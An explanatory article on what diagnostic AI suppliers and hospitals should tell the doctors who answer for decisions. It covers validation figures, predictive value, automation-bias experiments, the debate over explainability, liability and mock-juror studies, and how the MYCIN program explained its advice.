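# What diagnostic AI systems must tell the doctors who answer for the decision

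## How a doctor uses and checks a machine's diagnosis

A diagnostic AI system is software that suggests a diagnosis, a risk or a finding about a patient to a clinician. Some systems analyse images such as mammograms or photographs of moles, and others use heart tracings, laboratory values or written notes. A few act alone, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how such systems affect doctors' reasoning, describes one that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the result. Most systems leave the decision to a doctor, who considers the output alongside what else she knows about the patient and is responsible for what happens next. How well she can do this depends partly on the system's accuracy and partly on what its makers tell her about it.

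A trial at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, put primary care doctors in the following position in 2019 and 2020. A patient has an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity, for a reason unrelated to heart failure. Later the family doctor gets an email saying that an AI program has analysed the tracing and rated the patient as likely to have a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The email suggests an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that can confirm this or rule it out. The patient has no symptoms. The doctor could not have made this suggestion herself, and looking at the tracing again will hardly help her, because the program draws on patterns beyond those that conventional ECG reading picks up (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence–enabled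 electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*).

The scan costs about $1,800, according to Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. Somebody also has to telephone a person who feels well and bring up heart failure "because a computer said so", as one clinician in the trial put it. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 of these clinicians after the trial. All of them could correctly describe what the tool was for. Many of their doubts concerned particular patients. One clinician received alerts about people with known heart disease and, after the first couple, "started almost disregarding" them. Another got an alert about a patient with end-stage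 liver failure and wondered whether it could be correct for someone so ill. Others suspected that the program had been trained on patients unlike their own.

### Three questions behind one alert

A doctor who receives a machine's diagnosis needs to know whether the system works well in general, whether it works for patients like this one, and whether it is right this time. People often treat these as a single question of "trust", but each takes a different kind of information to answer.

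Validation studies measure how accurate a system is in general. Researchers run it on patients whose true condition they know from a better test and count how often it is right and wrong. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it leaves unflagged. For one ECG program that American regulators have cleared, Bollmann and colleagues report a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%, based on almost 14,000 recordings from four health systems. Researchers can also run a trial to test whether doctors who receive the alerts find more disease. At the Mayo Clinic, doctors who received them found modestly more. Thao and colleagues report a confirmed low ejection fraction in 0.9% of patients whose doctors saw the results, compared with 0.6% of those whose doctors did not.

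To judge whether her patient resembles the people in the study, the doctor also needs the system's stated limits, meaning the patients, inputs and settings for which the developer tested it, did not test it, or found that it works badly. The validation of the cleared ECG program left out patients with pacemaker rhythms. Of the 16,000 recordings it began with, 2,040 did not meet the device's input requirements, and sensitivity falls to 76.5% when the analysis takes those into account. Bollmann and colleagues note that in a separate comparison of four such programs, performance dropped in patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. A doctor whose patient has atrial fibrillation would want to know that before she reads the alert. Some limits may become apparent only when the system is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer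 screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 British mammograms from five screening services. When the researchers then ran it at twelve sites, the incoming data differed so much from the earlier data that they had to reset the score at which it flags a woman.

A system may be accurate on average and suited to this sort of patient, yet still be wrong about the individual. An explanation or a statement of uncertainty can help the doctor judge the single case. An explanation is anything the system shows to support a suggestion, such as a rule, a mark on an image, written reasoning or a citation. Uncertainty is usually stated as a probability, whose usefulness depends on its calibration, the match between stated and actual frequency. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% probability of having a disease will have it. Calibration alone does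 not make a system informative. A program that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor tell which patients have the disease.

Many systems turn the probability into a label, and the label can mislead. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed 1,230 skin lesions through British specialist clinics and found that the AI had named the final laboratory diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases, although it was highly sensitive to cancer. One reason suggested in the paper is that the software may present a lesion as melanoma when it puts the chance of melanoma at 5%, because missing a melanoma is much worse than making a needless referral. That policy is defensible, but the dermatologist sees the word "melanoma" without the 5%, so it reads like a diagnosis.

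A doctor also cannot work out calibration from her own experience, except very slowly. As Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and calibration is a property of hundreds of cases together. Somebody else has to measure it and tell her. A good answer to one of the three questions also cannot make up for a bad or missing answer to another. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) argues this about explanations, which it says cannot make up for poor calibration or too little clinical validation.

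### What an alert is worth depends on who gets tested

Sensitivity and specificity measure how a system performs on patients whose disease status is already known. A doctor who receives an alert doesn't yet know whether the patient is ill, so she needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. This value depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested.

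Doctors might use a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients in a family doctor's clinic and 1,000 on a hospital ward. In the clinic, 2% of patients have the disease. On the ward, 20% do, because patients there are already sicker.

| Of 1,000 patients | Clinic, 2% ill | Ward, 20% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 20 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Healthy but flagged | 98 | 80 |
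| All flagged | 116 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 18 of 116, about 16% | 180 of 260, about 69% |
| Ill among the unflagged | 2 of 884 | 20 of 740 |

The software is identical in both columns. In the clinic five alerts out of six are false, and on the ward more than two out of three are true. The reason is simply that the clinic has 980 healthy people in whom a 10% error rate can do its work, and only 20 ill ones to find. Written out, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who are ill:

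positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

An alert from this system multiplies the odds of disease by nine wherever the system is used (its 90% detection rate divided by its 10% false-alarm rate). If the disease is rare, the odds are still fairly low after an alert.

The same arithmetic applies to real products. The cleared ECG program had a positive predictive value of 30.5% in its validation. Given its sensitivity and specificity, that implies about 8% of the people in the sample had the condition. Thao and colleagues estimate that 1.4% to 2.2% of the general population has symptomless weakness of the heart. At a prevalence of 2%, the program's positive predictive value would fall just below 10%. A doctor using it at that prevalence who had read only the validation summary would think its alerts three times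 as reliable as they were. Brain aneurysms are also present in about 2% of people, and Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* that when a condition is this rare, even a highly accurate test yields more false alarms than true ones.

An alert with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the Mayo Clinic trial, the program flagged 692 of the 11,573 patients whose doctors received results. Just under half of the 692 had an ultrasound, and a little over 22% of those scanned had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, compared with 1.3% of patients scanned without an alert. Doctors chose whom to scan, so the 22% figure may not apply to the flagged patients who weren't scanned. An alert that is wrong more than three times in four can still be a good reason to order an ultrasound, but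 it would be a poor reason to tell a patient that she has heart failure. The doctor needs to know the approximate predictive value to distinguish between these uses.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These must be measured separately, because a doctor who accepts all advice will do well on the cases where the system is right, and one who ignores all of it will do well on the rest. The clinician who began disregarding the ECG alerts risked ignoring correct advice, whereas most research has looked at whether doctors accept wrong advice.

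A specialist can check the software's diagnosis against her own judgment, which a non-specialist (a qualified doctor working outside her own specialty) mostly cannot do. If a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the software labels it melanoma, the disagreement alerts her that one of them has made a mistake, so she looks again. A family doctor whose own impression of such moles is close to a coin toss will disagree with the software about half the time whether it is right or wrong, so she learns almost nothing from a disagreement. It is reasonable for her to defer if the system is right more often than she is, because deferring will on average serve her patients better than her own guess would. But she then passes on every one of the system's errors, and she cannot tell which ones they are unless something that comes with the advice helps her identify them.

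Automation bias is the general tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it does not flag, without adequate checking. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* separates errors of commission, where the doctor acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Heavy workload, complicated tasks, shortage of time and confidence in the system all make automation bias more likely.

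The best-known measurement in radiology comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast images that guides what happens to the patient next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

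| Readers | Mean mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, and their difference in skill showed only when the suggestions were wrong. The inexperienced readers gave the supposed AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own ratings a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Yet they rejected some of the correct suggestions, and they also missed most of the errors. Their rates work out to about 25 correct answers on the forty test mammograms, compared with 28 if they had copied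 every suggestion.

Sánchez notes that twelve errors in forty is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The readers never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how many of the twelve they would have got right alone. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can be swayed by wrong advice, but only weak evidence of how often this happens in a working clinic.

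Later small studies with commercial software supply the missing comparison. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, nine radiologists looked for brain aneurysms with and without an AI system. Where the software had marked a normal vessel by mistake, the three least experienced were certain that the vessel was clear in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the mark. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the mark. This suggests that experience helps protect against false alarms, the only kind of error this comparison covers. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, on cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity on these cases was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI.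 On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. All ten read unaided first, and the researchers had packed the test set with AI errors, so the exact size of the drop in sensitivity deserves some caution. Still, experienced readers seem to find it easier to dismiss a mark they can inspect than to search an image that has no mark.

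All of these people were radiologists reading radiology. Family doctors judging skin lesions are closer to the doctor with the email, and *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021) tested fifty of them in an online survey with a fictitious AI. Each doctor gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change her own. Correct advice raised the share of right diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8% on everyday lesions and from 37.5% to 54% on hard ones. On the two lesions where the AI was wrong, the share fell by about half, from 46% to 22%, even though the doctors had already made their own diagnoses. The study was a pilot with only two misleading cases, and the participants knew it was a simulation. Several of the authors also worked for a company that develops skin AI, though the drop in accuracy reflects poorly on such products.

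Only five of the fifty resisted the wrong diagnoses. They were the closest to being specialists, as they were more confident in dermatology than the others and more likely to regularly use a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. The problem may not be limited to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert, and a trial in which faulty suggestions from a language model, an AI model that produces text, had a similar effect.

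*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes some safeguards that Dratsch has proposed. Developers could show the probability of each output. Hospitals could teach users how the system reasons and make sure that doctors feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment did not test any of these safeguards.

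## Why a doctor who answers for a diagnosis needs to be able to check it

One of the safeguards that Dratsch proposed was to make sure that doctors feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability means being the person who must give reasons for a decision and bear its professional and legal consequences. Feeling accountable does little for a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad, and from that thought comes an argument about what the suppliers of diagnostic AI owe her. It runs roughly like this:

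1. A doctor who acts on a diagnosis must be able to justify the decision to the patient, to colleagues and, if things go badly, to a licensing board or a court.
2. She can justify it only by what she had reason to believe at the time.
3. If she relied on advice, her justification depends on her reasons for thinking the advice sound.
4. So whoever gives her advice, and leaves her to answer for the result, owes her those reasons.

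The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the state boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. It says doctors should be ready to explain why they followed an AI recommendation and should document their reasons if they depart from one. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The legal news site JD Supra describes the document as nonbinding, but the boards the FSMB represents can revoke a doctor's licence. According to *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024), doctors remain responsible even when a hospital or another employer supplied the AI. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial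 Intelligence Policy* (2024) also sets out what it expects of doctors "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice".

Patients seem to want the same thing. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians in Belgium about a planned tool to help doctors read prostate scans and avoid needless biopsies. The patients wanted an identifiable physician behind every decision. They forgave a doctor's errors more readily than a machine's, apparently because a doctor can explain herself, whether or not she is more accurate.

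The second step is that the doctor needs her reasons when she makes the decision. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, hold that a clinician's culpability depends on whether she decided reasonably, since the outcome is not a reliable guide to how sound the decision was. Experts in a later court case may obtain the system's parameters, validation results and regulatory file, which may help to show who was at fault, but these cannot give the doctor a reason she lacked when she decided.

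Most of the disagreement arises at the third step, because a doctor can think advice sound for very different kinds of reasons. She believes a potassium level from the laboratory because the laboratory is generally reliable, though she could not explain how the analyser works. When a colleague tells her that a rash is shingles, he may add that it stops at the midline and follows a single nerve. This is a case-level reason, a ground for this diagnosis in this patient that she can check against what she sees.

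The fourth step moves from what the doctor needs to what the supplier must tell her. Her need alone does not oblige the supplier to tell her anything. But the choice to use the tool is usually not hers, which weakens the reply that nobody forces her to use it. Hospitals buy these systems, and a radiologist in the Belgian study described pressure to adopt software that colleagues did not think they needed, for fear that they would "miss the boat". The supplier also knows things she cannot find out, such as which patients it left out of its tests. If it sells the tool on the understanding that doctors will answer for the errors, withholding that knowledge leaves them with a risk they cannot assess.

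This is a fair reason for requiring developers to inform doctors, but hospitals share that obligation because they choose the product. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) divides the responsibility in a similar way. It says developers should help physicians know when and how to use a tool, while hospitals and insurers that select tools should provide training, performance reports and regular reviews. The boards also want to be able to audit the tools so they can judge whether a doctor who relied on one acted properly.

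### Whether proven accuracy is reason enough

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known defence of opaque systems in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable, treat him as the figurehead of one side in a debate with no consensus and no trend towards one. London argues that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed many effective drugs long before anyone knew how they worked, and for some the mechanism is still unclear. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed in a theory that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, but trials later showed that the theory was wrong. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can understand it, and it misses more disease, patients are harmed.

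Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma made a more philosophical case for the position in 2021. On their account, a doctor has good grounds to believe an algorithm's result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives correct results most of the time. Validation, robustness tests, a track record and expert scrutiny all count as evidence of reliability, and none of them requires anyone to understand how the algorithm reached its result. They think that even with a well-founded belief about the diagnosis, the doctor and patient still have to decide on treatment, drawing on the doctor's experience and the patient's values.

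The review raises two objections to comparing diagnostic algorithms with drugs. First, a drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, whereas an algorithm can fail at another hospital in the same city. In Thailand, a retinal-screening model that had outperformed eye specialists during development could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting. Second, doctors who prescribe lithium, a common example of a drug whose mechanism is unknown, at least know who took part in the trials, so they can hesitate over a patient whose age or ethnicity the trials hardly covered.

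Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same with an opaque system, provided the developer publishes who was in the data. This is a good answer, and it makes the accuracy position more demanding than it first sounds. A system's accuracy gives a doctor a reason to rely on it only if she knows the accuracy figures, the population behind them and the system's limits. A defender of opaque systems should therefore insist on validation results and stated limits at least as firmly as anyone else, though he can consistently reject the demand for reasons in each case.

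They also offer a short mathematical argument. Let A be the set of all algorithms that could do some task, and let E be the subset that people can understand. The best member of E is also a member of A, so it cannot beat the best member of A:

best accuracy in E ≤ best accuracy in A

A rule that admits only explainable algorithms can therefore never raise the best accuracy available, and it may lower it. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show how large the loss is, and the loss could be zero. It also compares the best algorithms that could exist, while a hospital chooses among a handful of products. Some writers in the review think that simpler models often do better outside the laboratory because they are less likely to pick up quirks of the test data. An algorithm's accuracy can also differ from that of the doctor who uses it. Dratsch's least experienced readers would have scored higher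 by copying every suggestion than they did by using their own judgement.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

The argument for giving doctors a system's reasons in each case is strongest when doctor and system reach different diagnoses. One author in the review calls such a disagreement rationally irresolvable if the system is opaque. That is an overstatement, because the doctor can still compare the system's accuracy with her own. Suppose that a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of patients, a specialist for 80% and a family doctor for 55%, and that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. When they disagree, the system is right about 69% of the time against the specialist and 88% against the family doctor.

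| Of 1,000 patients | Specialist | Family doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and system disagree | 260 | 460 |
| System right | 180 | 405 |
| Doctor right | 80 | 55 |
| Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right | 31% | 12% |

If either doctor knows only general accuracy, she should defer to the system whenever they disagree. The specialist then loses 80 correct diagnoses and gains 180. To keep some of the 80, she needs information that differs from patient to patient, such as a reason she can check or a statement that the system is unsure about a particular case. The family doctor has less to recover, and her 55 correct answers are spread across 460 disagreements.

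Blackman and Veerapen doubt that an explanation would help a doctor check a diagnosis. Their argument concerns treatment recommendations but applies just as well to diagnosis. If the doctor has other knowledge to go on, she can weigh an unexplained output alongside it, much as she weighs clinical guidelines, about half of whose recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. If she has no other knowledge, she cannot assess the explanation either and has to trust the system's record. This second case is a problem for anyone who wants explanations for the sake of non-specialists, since it suggests that explanations help those doctors least.

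A family doctor who cannot diagnose a lesion may still be able to see that the software has reacted to a pen mark on the skin, or counted a symptom that the patient never had. Checking a fact takes less expertise than making the diagnosis. Experiments are needed to show whether doctors really catch errors this way, and some of the results are discouraging.

Doctors seem to want different things from different tests. In early 2024, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 Stockholm physicians who read ECGs daily or almost daily. None had used the newer AI on ECGs, though all routinely saw an older kind of automatic reading. One wanted to know which part of the tracing the algorithm had analyzed. Another would not simply accept a machine's finding of atrial fibrillation, but thought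 an answer without an explanation might be enough for other things, as it is for CRP, a blood marker of inflammation.

A doctor who knows where to look can confirm atrial fibrillation on an ECG tracing, and pointing her to the right stretch saves time. The low-ejection-fraction alert from the Mayo Clinic trial draws on patterns that a doctor does not see, so it is more like a CRP level, which nobody can confirm by looking at the blood. Highlighting part of that tracing would give most family doctors nothing to check. They need the alert's predictive value, its limits and a follow-up test. An alert can justify a scan without justifying a diagnosis, so the reasons a supplier must give depend partly on what it expects the doctor to do with the output.

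The Federation of State Medical Boards would not ban black boxes, and it accepts that a doctor may be unable to retrace an algorithm's steps. But it still expects her to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. She can justify her decision with her own findings and evidence that the AI is reliable. The demand for an interpretation is harder to make sense of, because if an algorithm is too complex for people to understand, her interpretation may be little more than a guess. Researchers also disagree about how much doctors need to understand. In the 58 articles covered by Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues' *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), some call for better knowledge of the underlying technology, while others think that validated results are enough.

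### Moving responsibility to whoever controls the tool

All of this assumes that the doctor should answer for the result, and some people reject that. The physicians Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed agreed that they are responsible, but complained of answering for a tool whose design and workings they do not control. One radiologist said that if radiologists had to supervise everything and keep the responsibility too, the software was "not worth the money". The radiologist said it would be better if the developers took on the responsibility, but admitted that this was unlikely.

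The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents she studied, including a plane crash and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the nearest human operator had only limited control over what happened but took the blame, which protected the technology and its makers. On this view, giving the doctor more information could even make things worse, because she would seem more in charge without having any more power over the system.

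The natural remedy is to give responsibility to whoever has control, and at least one company has accepted it. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and gives its result without a specialist reading the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it assumes liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. This fits the fourth step of the argument, where the supplier owes the doctor something because it leaves her to answer for its advice. A supplier that answers for the advice itself owes her less.

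The arrangement works for IDx-DR because the system has a narrow task and no one expects the family doctor to second-guess its reading. Most diagnostic systems, however, only give advice, and the outcome depends on what the doctor does with it. A developer that insured every such decision would presumably want to dictate it. Insurance can compensate a patient for harm, but the Belgian patients wanted a person who could explain why the harm happened. Even with IDx-DR, someone has to decide whether a particular patient should have the test and explain what the result means.

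One of the Stockholm physicians suggested a more workable split, in which developers answer for how the tool functions and the doctor answers for the decision she reaches with her patient. But holding developers to their part requires a statement of how the tool should perform and on which patients, and the doctor needs much the same information to answer for her decision.

Professional bodies have not shifted responsibility to developers. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, issued a position paper on AI at the end of August 2026. The college's announcement, *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026), asks doctors to use AI in ways that preserve their own judgement. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the paper contends AI itself cannot be accountable. ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in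 medical practice* (2026) concludes that using AI does not remove the physician's responsibility to provide appropriate care. These statements deal more with what physicians must do than with what developers must disclose. The FSMB (2026) has set up a workgroup to draft recommendations on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician, which may present harder cases.

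### How negligence law and mock jurors treat the doctor

In common-law countries, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to act with the skill and care of a reasonably competent doctor in that position, and so caused the harm. A wrong diagnosis alone does not prove negligence. On one view in Blackman and Veerapen's review, the outcome also does not depend on whether the doctor knew how the software worked, since doctors use plenty of technology that they do not understand.

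A legal analysis quoted there gives a fairly precise rule for a doctor who follows bad advice. The law expects her to exercise independent judgement, but she breaches the standard only if the reasons for departing from the system's answer were obvious enough to a professional. An explanation with a glaring mistake, or a printed warning that the developer never tested the system on children, can therefore help her avoid an error, but it also makes the error harder to excuse if she follows the advice anyway. A doctor who receives only the answer has a better defence in this one respect, though she has less information to judge it by.

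Other writers expect courts to be less forgiving. They imagine a doctor arguing that the AI's output seemed reasonable and the patient's lawyer replying that the injury proves it wasn't. That reply is legally weak because it judges the decision by its result, but jurors may still find it persuasive. Two experiments give some idea of how jurors react.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four short scenarios. In each, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. They were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care. The researchers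 concluded that liability law was unlikely to discourage doctors from using such tools.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read nothing about AI, some read that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and some read that the AI had found it. In the brain-bleed story, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had caught it. In a further group, told both that the AI had caught the bleed and how often its alarms are false, about 49% sided with the patient. Telling participants the false-alarm rate made less difference in the cancer story.

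The participants in both studies read brief vignettes alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to argue with, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The differences between the groups are more informative. A radiologist who overrules an alert and turns out to be wrong looks much worse than one who had no alert, so she has a motive to follow alerts she doubts. Some authors in the review fear this sort of defensive medicine. Telling people the false-alarm rate weakens that motive, at least for the brain bleed, because it shows them why a careful doctor might have dismissed the alert. If the developer publishes the rate, she can use it when deciding whether to follow an alert and when explaining her decision later.

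### Duties that come before any harm

Lawsuits determine who should answer for damage after it happens. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, are more interested in forward-looking responsibility, meaning the duties and skills that prevent damage. Two of the three are the defenders of opaque systems discussed above, so they are not indirectly calling for explanations. They think the ethical debate has focused too much on design, because a well-designed tool still fails when its user does not know how to use it.

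Sand and colleagues start from a list of ten activities that a trainee radiologist must master before her teachers let her work unsupervised, such as interpreting scans and communicating the results. The list covers failures between people and leaves out failures of technology. They add six duties with image-reading AI in mind. They address these duties to physicians, but a physician can hardly carry out most of them unless somebody gives her the means. The last column of the table lists what we infer she would need.

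| Duty | Reason for it | What the doctor must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Tell patients about uncertainty | Few systems had been through tests in real clinics, so the published accuracy may not carry over | Sensitivity, specificity and the settings in which the developer measured them |
| Judge whether an output is reasonable | She has to notice when the system goes wrong | The range of outputs to expect for a given kind of input |
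| Know the input data and their quality | Real patients and images may differ from the training data | A description of the data, minimum standards for inputs and a warning when an input falls short |
| Watch for decline in her own skill | Doctors who stop reading images get worse at it | Time to practise, and a way to record her own reading before she sees the system's |
| Remember how narrow the task is | A system that finds one cancer will usually overlook others | A list of what the system looks for and what it ignores |
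| Monitor performance over time | Software updates or tampering can change the results unnoticed | Notice of every change, and regular counts of right and wrong outputs |

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm would give patients a right to contest an AI diagnosis, including a right to know about the system's data and testing and how work is divided between doctor and machine. Sand and colleagues sympathise, but they object that this puts the burden on the people least able to assess a dataset. They would rather train doctors to understand this information and, as a separate skill, to explain it.

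The duty to judge whether an output is reasonable comes closest to checking, and it is much easier for some doctors than for others. Sand and colleagues give the example, which they admit is exaggerated, of a system that suggests prostate cancer on the basis of a brain scan. Any doctor would catch that. But when software wrongly tells a family doctor that a mole is harmless, the output is plausible, and knowing the range of possible answers will not help her catch the error. Sand and colleagues wrote the duty for radiologists, and it suits them. Because a non-specialist is less able to judge the output, the supplier has to tell her the limits and uncertainties that apply to the patient in front of her.

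A system may also give no sign of doubt. A radiologist told Koshmanova and colleagues that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Physicians in that study thought AI would be most useful in the grey zones of diagnosis, where they also had the least confidence in it.

Sand and colleagues want radiologists to keep track of a system's reliability, the last duty in the table, but this is too much to ask of an individual. As with calibration, one doctor sees too few cases to notice a gradual change, and she often never learns how a case turned out. Hospitals can count errors across all their doctors. Allgårdh and colleagues recommend that they do so locally, and that they also count alerts and the investigations that follow. Without such counts, a doctor may go on justifying her decisions with an accuracy figure that stopped being true after an update.

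## MYCIN, an early medical program built to explain its advice

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that could give a doctor the reasons for its diagnosis in each case. They meant it for doctors who were treating a serious infection but had little experience with such infections. These doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism. The doctor answered questions at a computer terminal, and MYCIN worked out which organisms were likely and recommended drugs and doses. It first covered infections of the blood, and the team later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain what it does.

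### Working backwards from a goal

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from specialists. Rule 037, for example, has four conditions. The organism must be Gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory test) and rod-shaped, it must grow with or without oxygen, and the patient must have caught the infection outside hospital. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

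A program could start from the facts about a patient and apply every rule that fits them. MYCIN started from what it had to find out and looked for rules that could settle it, a method that programmers call backward chaining. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce in part, the chain runs like this:

1. The goal is to identify an organism from the patient's blood, so the program looks up the rules that can conclude an identity.
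2. One of these rules points to the bacterium *Neisseria* if the organism is Gram-negative and round. No rule can work out the result of the Gram stain, so the program asks the doctor. This organism is a rod, so the *Neisseria* rule cannot apply.
3. Rule 003 can identify the organism by comparing it with the members of its bacterial family. The program doesn't yet know the family, so finding it becomes a new goal.
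4. Rule 037 can supply the family, and three of its four conditions already hold.
5. No rule can settle the fourth condition, so the program asks the doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

This was the fifteenth question of the consultation. Because the program led the conversation, it could ask for answers of a word or two and did not have to interpret unrestricted English. The drawback, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, was that a doctor could not volunteer a fact she knew to be crucial and had to wait until the program asked for it.

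### The WHY and HOW commands

At question 15, a doctor who wondered why the hospital mattered could type WHY instead of answering. The program first restated her question in full, so she could see how it had interpreted WHY. It then replied that her answer would help determine the organism's family, listed the three conditions of Rule 037 that it had already established, and gave the conclusion that would follow if the fourth also held. If she typed WHY again, the program moved one step up the chain of reasoning, replied that it needed the family to identify the organism, and displayed Rule 003.

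The HOW command showed the evidence behind a conclusion. Each condition on the screen had a number, so the doctor could type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program had established that the organism grew with or without oxygen. The program cited Rule 027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 to this conclusion and 0.2 to an organism that grows only without oxygen. When she typed HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question she had answered.

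These replies showed the reasoning the program had actually used, because MYCIN recorded its work during the consultation. The record held each goal, the questions it had asked and the rules it had tried, including whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. A HOW command looked up the goal in this record and printed the rules that had settled it. A WHY command found the rule that had prompted the question. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 standard components, each with its own English template, so the program could translate the rule it had just run into a readable sentence, without a separate part of the software composing a plausible justification afterwards. A language model's written reasons, by contrast, may differ from the reasoning that produced its answer.

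A non-specialist could use these answers to spot errors without knowing much about bacteria. If she had mistyped the Gram stain, the answer "You said so" would point her to her own mistake. If she knew that the patient had fallen ill on a ward, she could see that Rule 037 did not apply.

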